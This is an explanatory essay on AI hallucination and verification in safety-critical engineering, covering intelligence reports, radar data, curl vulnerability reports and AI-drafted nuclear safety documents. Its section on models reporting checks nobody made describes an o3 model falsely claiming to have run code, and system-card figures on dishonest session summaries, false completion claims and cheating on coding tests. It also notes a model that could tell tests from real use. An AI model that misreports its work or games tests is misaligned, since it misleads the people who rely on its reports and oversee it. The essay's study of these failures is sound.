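*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so a developer who trains for high scores will favour models that guess. In figures OpenAI published with the paper, its model o4-mini answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

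The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold and penalise errors accordingly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of nine points, guessing pays only above 90%. Engineering reviews already work a little like this, in that an engineer who invents a failure rate risks more than one who leaves the cell blank. The blank cell is also more useful to the next reader, who can see that somebody still has to find the number.

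Better grading would not make a model's very small probabilities trustworthy. Checking calibration requires outcomes, and nobody will see enough of them to check a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Engineers use statistical models to predict software reliability, and Butler and Finelli wrote that these models' accuracy at moderate failure rates gives little reason to expect accuracy at extremely low ones. Similarly, if a language model is right about 90% of the statements it rates as 90% certain, that is not evidence that its one-in-a-billion estimates are accurate.

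A tool can support a number by calculating it from real test data. Given the log of 50 valve trials, a current model can write and run a short program that returns the lower limit of 94%, and a reviewer can rerun it. The reviewer has to trust the log and the method, but can inspect both and ignore how sure the model sounds.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts often judge events that will happen once or not at all, so they seldom have a test log to cite. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), the US intelligence community's standard for analysis, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and the directive assigns percentages to the words for it. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgement, including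 the quality of the sources and how much the analysts had to assume. To prevent confusion, the directive does not allow analysts to state both in the same sentence.

Likelihood and confidence can differ widely. Anyone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, and more evidence will barely change that assessment. An analyst with one talkative but unproven informant might judge it very likely that a ship carries missile parts but have low confidence in that judgement, which one photograph of the hold could overturn.

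A summary can easily lose the distinction between how likely something is and how confident analysts are in that judgement. Suppose the original reads: "The ship is likely to be carrying missile parts. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on a single source." A language model asked for one line might write "The ship may be carrying missile parts", which blends both kinds of doubt into one vague word, or "The ship is likely to be carrying missile parts", which drops the warning about the source. If a second tool then turns that line into a briefing, the text it works from will contain no sign of the warning. Human editors make the same cuts, but they can usually ask the analyst what the sentence meant.

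A false intelligence report from spring 2026 shows why the basis of a judgement matters. The report, which circulated in the US military during the US war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst in Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which draws on CNN's account.

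Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the cargo was. Neither the command nor the Pentagon commented. If the account is right, the second use of AI did the more lasting damage. People tend to question an odd answer in a chat window, but officers are used to acting on a standard report, and its format implies that an analyst has weighed the sources. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

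### Invented radar data in fighter design

Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer linked to the Chengdu institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter, has described how a wrong figure can gradually lead to a military failure. His paper appeared on 20 June 2026 in *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, a journal run by the state arms maker Norinco. According to MiGFlug's *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI* (2026), an aviation blog's summary of the South China Morning Post's August report on the paper, Zhang considers language models useful for searching large amounts of data and analysing weapons, but warns that they can invent an aircraft's size, payload, speed or combat radius, and give the wrong ranges and frequency bands for radars.

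*Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the warning, explains that designers begin with the threats the aircraft will meet, including the positions and ranges of enemy radars and the areas that missiles can reach. These figures determine how stealthy the aircraft must be, which sensors it carries and how far it must fly. Invented values may fall within a believable range and come with correct technical terms, so an engineer will find the error only by comparing them with a reliable source.

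A small error can have a large effect. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects back. Suppose that a model gives a radar's range against a standard target as 400 kilometres when the true figure is 480. To remain hidden at the planned distance, the aircraft must then have a cross-section smaller by a factor of

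(480/400)⁴ ≈ 2.07

An 80-kilometre error in one cell of a table has left the aircraft reflecting twice as much radar energy as it should. A wrong frequency band could be worse, because shapes and coatings that defeat a radar with a three-centimetre wavelength may do little against one with a two-metre wavelength.

Zhang's other examples concern physics and geography. RBC-Ukraine's *Вигадує характеристики та зброю* reports his warning that generated content can contradict basic physical laws or real operating limits. Antipov mentions a material recommended for loads beyond its fatigue limit, a route longer than the aircraft can fly, and military bases that do not exist. If analysts load invented bases into a simulation, it will include nonexistent forces in the enemy's strength, and its output will look like independent support for the original mistake.

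None of these accounts describes an aircraft that engineers designed around an invented figure. The paper is a warning about what could happen, and it gives no error rate. It deserves some weight because of its source and because the tools are probably in use. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that China's military and defence industry had likely bought generative AI for open-source and technical intelligence.

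According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Zhang proposes restricting models to trusted military data, building searchable knowledge bases for checking facts, writing more exact prompts, and having different AI systems check each other's conclusions. Human analysts can still make the final decision, but checking every item in detail becomes harder as the volume grows. Cross-checking between AI systems may miss errors, because two models trained on the same inaccurate web pages may agree on the same wrong radar band, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed together. A searchable knowledge base is more promising, since an engineer can open a radar's entry and see whether its range was measured, estimated or left blank.

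## Verified, validated, compliant: what these words require

A report can also claim a check without giving a number. "The changeover logic is verified" means somebody compared the logic with its requirements and kept the evidence. If nobody did, the sentence is false, even if the logic is correct.

### What each word reports

Many engineering standards build on definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management. Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. Validation is confirmation, also through objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application", in the wording of *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering. If tests show that a brake valve closes within the one second its specification allows, engineers have verified it. The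 valve still fails validation if pilots on a wet runway need the brakes back in half a second.

People also use "validation" more loosely. The SEBoK entry includes a project management definition under which validation often involves acceptance by an outside customer. A supplier who writes "validated" may therefore mean that the product went through a series of flight tests or that a customer accepted it.

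The evidence behind the word "verified" can come from an inspection, a second calculation by another method or a review of documents, according to Electropedia (2024), the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. An engineer can use the word after running 400 tests or after reading a design document and finding nothing wrong. According to IEEE's description of IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, engineers check the products of each development activity against that activity's requirements. Code can therefore pass verification against a design that is wrong.

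Qualification overlaps with verification, and Electropedia notes that people sometimes call verification a "qualification process". Engineers mostly use "qualification" for showing that a design, part or tool is fit for a defined role. For example, they test a controller on a vibration table before that model goes into any aircraft.

ISO/IEC 17000 (2020), the vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines certification as attestation by a third party, meaning a body that neither supplies the product nor has an interest in using it. Aviation authorities approve software as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, so a brochure that offers "certified" flight software as a separate product needs checking.

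Compliance, which ISO 9000 calls conformity, means only that something fulfils a requirement. A supplier can claim it without any outside body agreeing. A useful statement of compliance names the clause and the person who judged that the product meets it.

### One sentence taken apart

Suppose that a language model drafts this sentence for a project summary: "The flight-control software has been validated to 99.97% reliability in accordance with DO-178C." A manager could easily copy it into a presentation. A reviewer who wanted to check it would need seven things:

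| What a reviewer needs | What the sentence gives |
|---|---|
| Item and version | "The flight-control software", with no version or target computer |
| Requirement | A whole standard, but no requirement for this software |
| Method | "Validated", which could mean flight tests, simulation or a customer's approval |
| Environment | Nothing |
| Result | A percentage with no unit and no number of trials |
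| Anomalies, such as failed tests and open problem reports | Nothing |
| Who checked, and when | Nothing, because "has been validated" leaves out the person |

The percentage is worse than it looks. If it means that 99.97% of flights pass without a software failure, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft making four flights a day each would have

4,000 × 0.0003 = 1.2 failures a day

If the 99.97% figure is per flight hour, the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 hours. That is 300,000 times the one-in-a-billion hourly rate that regulators use as a guide for failures that could destroy an aircraft. No practical amount of testing could support a figure good enough to meet that guide.

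DO-178C could not have produced the figure either. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published it in 2011 as a set of objectives for developing software. Level A has 71 of them, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. One objective is that the code agrees with the design, and another is that the tests cover the requirements.

At Level A the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "apply the brakes if the pilot presses the pedal and the wheels are on the ground", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the pedal pressed and one with only the wheels on the ground. All three would still pass if the designers had forgotten a condition, such as whether the wheels are turning.

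A team that meets all the DO-178C objectives produces plans, reviews, test results and problem reports. No step produces a failure rate, and DO-178C warns against inferring one from the software level. "Validated" does not fit the standard either, because DO-178C covers software verification. System engineers use other guidelines to determine whether the system's requirements are the right ones.

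With invented details, a version that a reviewer could accept might read:

> From 2 to 13 March 2026, the verification team ran the 412 tests in procedure TP-07, issue C, on flight-control software version 4.2.1, using the production computer in the integration rig. The software passed 409 tests and failed three, all for requirement FC-118, which covers its response to the loss of one airspeed sensor. Problem report PR-206 is still open. Engineers from outside the development team reviewed the results on 20 March. The results support the DO-178C Level A objectives for requirements-based testing but do not establish a failure rate.

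The reviewer can accept this statement and still refuse the software, because the statement now discloses the three failed tests. A model could invent all these details too, but somebody can check whether the problem report exists.

### When a model reports checks that nobody made

Models do make such claims without grounds. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-release o3 Model*, a study of an OpenAI model that had no tool for running code in the tests. The model often wrote that it had run code anyway, sometimes adding that it had used a laptop. In one conversation it gave a large number as prime and wrote that it had tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model wrote that it had made a copying mistake.

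Developers have since begun to measure the problem in their system cards, the test reports they publish with new models. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarise a coding session from a record containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as a failed test or a feature that was never built. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases and the later Claude Fable 5 in 4.6%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed Fable 5's system card. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, was 3.7%.

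The change affects how much a reader learns from a summary that mentions no problems. Suppose, as before, that an engineer starts out 80% confident that the work is sound, and that the model always gives sound work a clean summary. If it also gives one to 65.2% of faulty work, the odds become

4/0.652 ≈ 6.1

which is a probability of 86%. At 4.6% they become

4/0.046 ≈ 87

or almost 99%. That would be a useful summary, but only if the model hides failures no more often in the engineer's project than in Anthropic's test. It would also cover only failures that appear in the record of the session. If nobody tested a requirement, there is no failed test for the summary to mention.

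OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar trend. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to provoke dishonest answers, then counted final messages that misreported completed actions, verification, access to tools or work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol sent such messages four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the model gets a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

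A reviewer cannot tell from a ratio how many reports to distrust, since a fall from 80% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both fourfold. The underlying rates do not apply to everyday work either. OpenAI picked difficult cases and left out the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products, so false reports should be less common in ordinary use than in the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a wider range of situations, with about 3,200 automated investigations of each model. One scored behaviour is "false completion claims", where a model describes a task as complete, successful or verified when it is not. The scores combine frequency with severity, so they are not percentages. A separate test gave each model a dataset with a planted flaw, or analysis code that mishandled the data, for example by turning broken measurements into zeros. Opus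 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 pointed out the problem every time.

These are good results, but they come mostly from the companies that sell the models, and the models may behave differently in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examined Opus 5 before its release, found that the model could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked. The institute warned that good performance might not reflect behaviour in deployment. Its tests concerned sabotage of safety research, but the same doubt applies to tests of honesty. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 gave a confident answer although it was unsure. On factual questions without web access, Opus 5 gave more right answers than Opus 4.8 but also more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often.

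A report of passing tests can also be true and still mislead. Developers give models coding problems whose tests can be passed only by cheating, for example by recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 4a*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview system card. When the prompt included an instruction not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5% respectively. If a model cheated in this way, "all tests passed" would be true, but a reviewer would have to read the code to see how the model passed.

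### Proofs of the wrong property

"Formally verified" is a stronger claim than "tested". It means somebody has proved mathematically that a program has a stated property, usually with software that checks each step of the proof. If a language model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, so the reader does not have to trust the model's reasoning. But the checker cannot determine whether the stated property is the one the engineers wanted, so it will accept a valid proof of a property that is useless to them.

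Suppose that a program converts the position of a brake pedal, p, from 0 to 100%, into a hydraulic pressure, c(p), with a maximum of 3,000 psi. A model proposes this safety property:

0 ≤ c(p) ≤ 3,000 for every p from 0 to 100

The intended program, c(p) = 30p, satisfies the property, but so does c(p) = 0, which never applies the brakes. An engineer could add that full pedal must give full pressure, and that pressing harder must never reduce the pressure. These requirements rule out c(p) = 0 but still allow a program that does nothing up to 99% pedal travel and then applies full pressure at 100%. Only a tighter property, such as c(p) = 30p, excludes both. Even then, the proof does not show that 30 psi for each percent of pedal travel is right for the aircraft, which is a matter for validation.

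A property can also be true only because its condition is never met. "Whenever p is above 100 and below 0, the pressure is safe" holds for every program, since no such p exists. In practice the impossible condition is usually harder to see, because it may come from two assumptions on different pages. Assumptions can also exclude the case that matters. A proof that assumed the parts of a brake controller always agree would not have covered the 1998 A320 accident, in which they disagreed.

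People wrote trivially true properties long before language models did. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of properties were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the design's environment.

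*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write specifications. It gave them 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language whose software can check proofs, and used test cases to judge whether each specification allowed right answers and excluded wrong ones. The best model wrote a satisfactory specification for only about half the tasks and completed fewer than one proof in twenty. The tasks were short exercises and the models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools, which are far better at proofs. But better proving does not fix a weak specification, and a finished proof may make one more convincing.

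Reviewers can easily check the property by trying it on a program they know is bad, such as c(p) = 0. If that program passes, the property needs more work. They can also ask the tool for one realistic case that meets all the assumptions, and question the proof if the tool finds none.

### The curl project and its vulnerability reports

Anyone who submits a vulnerability report also claims that somebody has checked the code and found a way to attack it. In 2025 the curl project received many reports for which nobody had done this. One report, in May, described an attack through the HTTP/3 protocol and named a function that did not exist in the software concerned. By Stenberg's count, fewer than one in twenty of that year's reports described a real vulnerability.

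Stenberg tried several remedies, according to an account of one of his talks on LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He used a form to ask people submitting reports whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little, but not enough to save the reward programme.

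AI tools were also finding real flaws in curl. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week, December 13* that the project received six reports in one week of December 2025 and judged two to be obvious AI rubbish. He added that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

Rubbish reports largely disappeared in spring 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. But 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. The end of the rewards may have driven away people hoping for easy money, and the tools had also improved. Stenberg's figures cannot separate the two causes. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

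In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a report sent to the curl project in May by someone who had used Anthropic's Mythos model to examine its code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and, according to its description of the method, the analysis had checked every finding a second time against the source code. Curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. "Confirmed" meant only that a second AI check had reached the same conclusion as the first. However, the report also described about twenty other bugs with hardly any false alarms, and Stenberg credits earlier AI tools with prompting 200 to 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

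A reproducible demonstration lets a maintainer test such a claim without trusting whoever wrote it. A good one includes a short script, the exact version of curl, and the expected and actual results. The maintainer runs the script, and if curl writes past the end of a block of memory, a checking tool stops the program and shows the line responsible. The maintainer then applies a fix and reruns the script, and the error should disappear. A report about an imaginary function fails the first time the maintainer runs the script. The maintainer also has to read the script, since a badly written one can cause the crash by itself.

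Demonstrations have become common because AI tools can now write them. They show whether something happens, but people still have to decide whether it matters. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with scripts to reproduce them. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

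Most of the 36 bugs were real faults whose severity the tool had overstated. This is a much smaller error than inventing a function, but it still takes up time. Stenberg writes that the key maintainers are overloaded and many reports rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Some findings are serious, though. For its October 2026 release, the project prepared fixes for 22 vulnerabilities and rated one of them "high", a rating it had given only twice since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. He does not say whether AI found that one.

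No script can show that a program has no flaws. The Mythos report listed the many parts of curl that the analysis had covered and stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg attributes 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Some of those may have been found before the scan, so they do not prove that Mythos missed anything. A team that wants to rely on a clean scan could plant a few known flaws in a copy of the code and see how many the tool finds.

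## Traceable evidence: AI-written nuclear documents and invented references

Unlike a curl maintainer, who can rerun a script, readers of a safety document have to check most statements by following them back to something another person measured, calculated or decided. Traceability is the ability to follow a statement back to the requirement, record, test or source it rests on. If a summary gives a brake valve's closing time as 210 milliseconds and cites section 3 of test report TR-114, anyone with access to the report can look it up. When the supplier changes the valve, engineers can also search for every document that cites TR-114 and see which figures need a new test.

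Such a reference can fail in three ways:

- The source does not exist. Nobody wrote a report numbered TR-114.
- The source exists but does not support the statement. TR-114 gives a closing time of 310 milliseconds, or mentions 210 only as a target.
- The source supports the statement, but for another configuration or version. The engineers measured 210 milliseconds on a valve with an older seal.

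A reader can discover an invented report by asking for a copy, but has to open the report and read section 3 to find a misquoted figure. The reference to the older seal is the hardest error to notice, because the number, section and report all match, and the reader has to know from another source which seal the aircraft now has. People made this kind of mistake without AI, for example when other companies relied on GS Yuasa's nail test of a development unit as evidence for the production battery.

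### A safety chapter for a hypothetical reactor

Nuclear safety documents depend heavily on such references. Before a test reactor can run under the US Department of Energy's authorisation, its developers need a documented safety analysis, which describes the facility, analyses its hazards and possible accidents, and explains how staff will manage safety. A preliminary version covers the design, and a fuller one follows before the reactor operates.

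In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory had an AI tool write one chapter of a preliminary analysis. The analysis covers a real facility in the containment building of an earlier experimental reactor, which can host new reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat. The reactor in the analysis is a generic gas-cooled design that the laboratory's staff made up. The chapter describes the plant in general terms and summarises the safety case, so it contains more description than accident analysis.

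The tool was a pre-release Microsoft program for writing permit documents, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model. It used retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model passages from chosen documents to work from:

1. The program cuts the source documents into chunks, here of about 1,200 tokens each.
2. A second model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a user asks for a section, the program converts the request in the same way and picks the chunks whose numbers are closest.
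4. The language model receives these chunks with the request and writes the section.

Nothing in the last step ensures that the model copies a value correctly, and the model draws on its training as well as on the chunks.

The sources included design descriptions, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation and a failure modes and effects analysis. The researchers also connected the tool to the store that holds the project's requirements and design data, and told it to look there before reporting that information was missing. If every chapter takes its values from one record, those values should be consistent across chapters.

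### Scores and errors

For one section, on the plant's major structures, the researchers gave the same request to the Microsoft tool and to two chatbots. They scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Criterion | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
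| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The worst error concerned the containment building, which has to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The design document limits its leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a test pressure of 10 psi. Both chatbots gave this figure, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which appears in none of the source documents. If an engineer later took the leak test limit from this chapter, a building leaking 9,000 cubic centimetres a second would pass despite exceeding the design limit.

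The tool that got the leak rate wrong scored higher for citation than ChatGPT, which got it right. That tool named its source documents within the text, while ChatGPT put them in a list without linking individual statements to sections. Claude cited a document and section for each technical statement. In explaining these scores, Sinha Roy and colleagues discuss the placement and detail of the references, but they do not report checking whether each one supported its sentence.

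Claude's perfect score deserves a second look for the same reason. As an example of good technical detail, the researchers quote its description of the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a reading leaves its permitted range. The description says the system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, meaning that any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown. Two sentences later, it gives the system three channels, A, B and C, in separate racks. The discrepancy may have a good explanation, such as a fourth channel somewhere else or a contradiction in the source documents. "2-out-of-4" also appears in curly brackets, which might mark a provisional value. A reviewer should still ask about the discrepancy, which the researchers do not mention.

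They also call the model Sonnet 4.6 in the comparison and Sonnet 4.5 in a later passage. The discrepancy is probably left over from a draft, but it is a small example of the version problem, because anyone repeating the test would need to know which model to use.

The comparison was uneven because GPT-4o was much older than the other two models. OpenAI released it in May 2024, with knowledge up to October 2023, while the others came out in December 2025 and February 2026. The laboratory used GPT-4o because its part of Microsoft's government cloud was approved only for GPT-4 series models. The cloud service was due to retire GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, about a month after the date of the study. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how the same tool would perform with a newer model. The case does show that secure computing requirements may leave staff who handle protected data using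 a model that other people have already replaced.

### How retrieval settings changed the text

The researchers also varied five retrieval settings one at a time, using the same section. One setting was the minimum relevance a chunk needed before the program passed it to the model. At 20%, the model added decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which many nuclear sites have but which the researchers could not clearly connect to the sources. At 100%, the text stayed close to the sources but left out details such as the wind and snow loads. At the starting value of 80%, it included these loads and followed the expected outline.

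Chunk size also affected the text. Chunks of 600 tokens gave the densest text, with the most standards and document numbers. With chunks of 2,400 tokens, the tool repeated its description of the reactor building almost word for word. Overlap between neighbouring chunks keeps a definition from being cut in half. With no overlap, the text did not reliably reach the later structures, and with an overlap of 360 tokens it began to loop.

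These observations are useful hints for anyone setting up such a tool, but they are weak evidence. A model's output differs from run to run, and the researchers report repeat runs for only one of the five settings. They read the drafts for coverage and detail but did not count false statements. A passage that cites many standards and document numbers looks well supported, but it also has more references that could be wrong.

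The researchers also marked down a note that may have been valuable. When the program added two neighbouring chunks on each side of every match, one draft contained a note that the dimensions were "to be confirmed from ECAR-7264", an engineering calculation. The researchers class this as a loss of quality, and a smooth sentence with an invented dimension would have scored better for style. The note would be a flaw in a finished document, but in a draft it points the engineer to the right report.

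### What the experts found, and where the 50 percent comes from

Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found it wordy and repetitive, with few numbers and no tables or figures. Some sections described what they should contain instead of supplying it. The chapter also included pieces of the tool's instructions, first-person remarks and parts of conversations between the AI agents that had divided up the work. These leftovers are easy to spot, but removing them makes the chapter look more finished without correcting any wrong values.

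Several of the factual errors would have been correct for another reactor. The chapter gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the building can host, and one analyst guessed that the model was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. It also described emergency core cooling and the use of boric acid for control, neither of which belongs to this design. The errors arose partly because the model that converted chunks into numbers could handle only text, so the tool missed parameters that the source documents gave in tables and diagrams. The sources also lacked some values, such as the shutdown margin, because nobody had settled them yet. GPT-4o's training data covered many reactors, so it could fill such gaps with details typical of other designs.

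The analysts nevertheless thought the draft was a useful start, and estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues report no timings of analysts writing the chapter themselves or correcting the draft, so the figure is the analysts' informed guess. Later, however, the researchers call it a "demonstrated" reduction, "validated through SME review" (review by subject-matter experts). They also expect newer models to save more than 50%.

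It is also unclear whose time the estimate covers. Suppose a chapter takes 100 hours to write by hand and 50 with an AI draft, but colleagues first spend 60 hours preparing sources and prompts. The first chapter then takes 110 hours in total, ten more than by hand. If the next one needs only ten hours of preparation, it takes 60 hours, which saves 40. The researchers expect to save time this way by reusing their templates, but they have not yet measured it.

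The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) gives a similar figure. The department says AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50 percent while improving accuracy, consistency and traceability, and cites a recent study by the laboratory's reactor innovation centre without giving its title. It may mean the February study, but the analysts' estimate there covered only the writing, and they had found errors and inconsistent references. If it means another study, readers need the title to check it.

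### The Everstar demonstration

The department's March 2026 announcement was about a second test with the same imaginary reactor. Everstar, which makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, used its program Gordian to convert a preliminary safety analysis into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. Gordian generated the 208-page document in one day. According to the department, a team of people would typically need four to six weeks.

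The tool worked from experts' safety analyses rather than analysing the reactor from scratch. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that the inputs included three such analyses, one each for the whole Idaho site, the test facility and the reactor. Gordian also had access to the NRC's public document database and federal regulations. Experts wrote instructions for each step. These instructions required the program to cite its sources, set out how one set of rules corresponds to the other, and included routines for the program to check its own work.

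An expert then examined the output for accuracy, gaps, consistency, grammar and structure. The department describes the verdict as favourable, and its spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found the document consistent with a "Revision 0", the first issue of an engineering document. Neither account gives the number of errors, the number of statements the expert traced to a source or the time the review took.

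This makes it hard to compare the one day with the four to six weeks, because the day covers generating a first issue and the weeks cover people completing the task. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes a page to compare the text with its sources, 208 pages would take 52 hours, or six and a half working days. Even with that review added, the tool would still save a lot of time.

The spokesperson also said that Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose that operators normally keep the coolant between 700 and 750 °C, and that the safety limit is 850 °C. A document that gives 850 °C as the top of the operating range would let them run right up to the safety limit in normal operation, leaving no margin. A citation would still lead to the right page, because both numbers are in the source. This weakness is hard to reconcile with the department's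 description of the output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

The department says the tool "comprehensively identified" missing information, and the spokesperson presents this as an advantage over human reviewers. Evaluators could test whether the tool's list of gaps is complete by removing some known facts from the sources, much like planting flaws in code.

The team plans to build an AI agent that will compare documents with NRC guidance and confirm that they are ready to submit. The agent could find a missing section, but a document can contain every item in the guidance and still have the wrong leak rate. The team is also developing a scheme that gives Gordian's work a confidence grade. The spokesperson mentioned a review tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, a pilot with approved safety documents from volunteers, and plans for a working group with the NRC.

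### Is licensing mainly paperwork?

Guerra and Khlaaf objected to this use of AI in November 2025, before either test. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, they argued that licensing is a process of analysis, not of producing documents. On this view, the important work happens when engineers calculate how hot the fuel gets after a loss of coolant, find that the temperature is too high and change the design. The document records that work, so producing it faster does not speed up the calculation.

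Everstar's demonstration partly supports them, because the one day does not include the months or years that experts spent on the safety analyses it started from. If a two-year licensing effort included six weeks of moving material from one format to another, doing that part instantly would save less than 6% of the total time.

The Energy Department, by contrast, describes rounds of manual document review and "minor clerical adjustments" that can take years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens in those rounds. Tools could save a great deal of time if regulators mostly send documents back over inconsistent values and missing references, but faster drafting will help little if they mostly ask for new calculations. Sorting the questions that the NRC sent to past applicants would provide better evidence on this than another demonstration.

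There is a reasonable case for the tools even if Guerra and Khlaaf are right about licensing. Few people can do nuclear safety analysis, and copying values between chapters takes time they could use to analyse accidents. The Energy Department wants experts to do less drafting and more review. People also make mistakes when copying values. Sinha Roy and colleagues complain that traditional safety analyses are static documents with limited traceability. If the leak-rate limit changes in a linked data store, a tool can find every chapter that uses it. Doing this by hand would be slow and error-prone.

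That benefit comes mostly from the data store, though, and the wrong leak rate shows what can happen when a language model writes the store's values into the document. A safer design would have an ordinary program insert each value directly from its record, as a spreadsheet does, and leave the model to write the surrounding sentences. This would not settle the objection about analysis. Habli and colleagues' suggestion that engineers come to understand a system by writing its safety case applies here too.

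### Broken references in ENISA's threat reports

Organisations that write about security have also had trouble with references. Governments and companies use the yearly threat survey from ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, to decide what to defend against. The October 2025 edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella et al., 2025), analysed 4,875 incidents, mainly from public sources, and cited primary sources in footnotes where possible. Readers need those footnotes to check claims such as the one that AI-supported campaigns made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. ENISA's own data concerns Europe, so readers can judge that figure only by finding out who counted and how.

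Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany, became suspicious of reports by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and checked the links. They concluded that ENISA had used AI in at least two reports without disclosing it, and the magazine Der Spiegel published their findings. According to heise's summary of the investigation, *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong (5.3%). *EU-Cybersicherheitsbehörde produzierte in Berichten Fehler durch KI*, by the German news agency dts Nachrichtenagentur, puts the share with dead links at just under 5%, which may be a narrower count.

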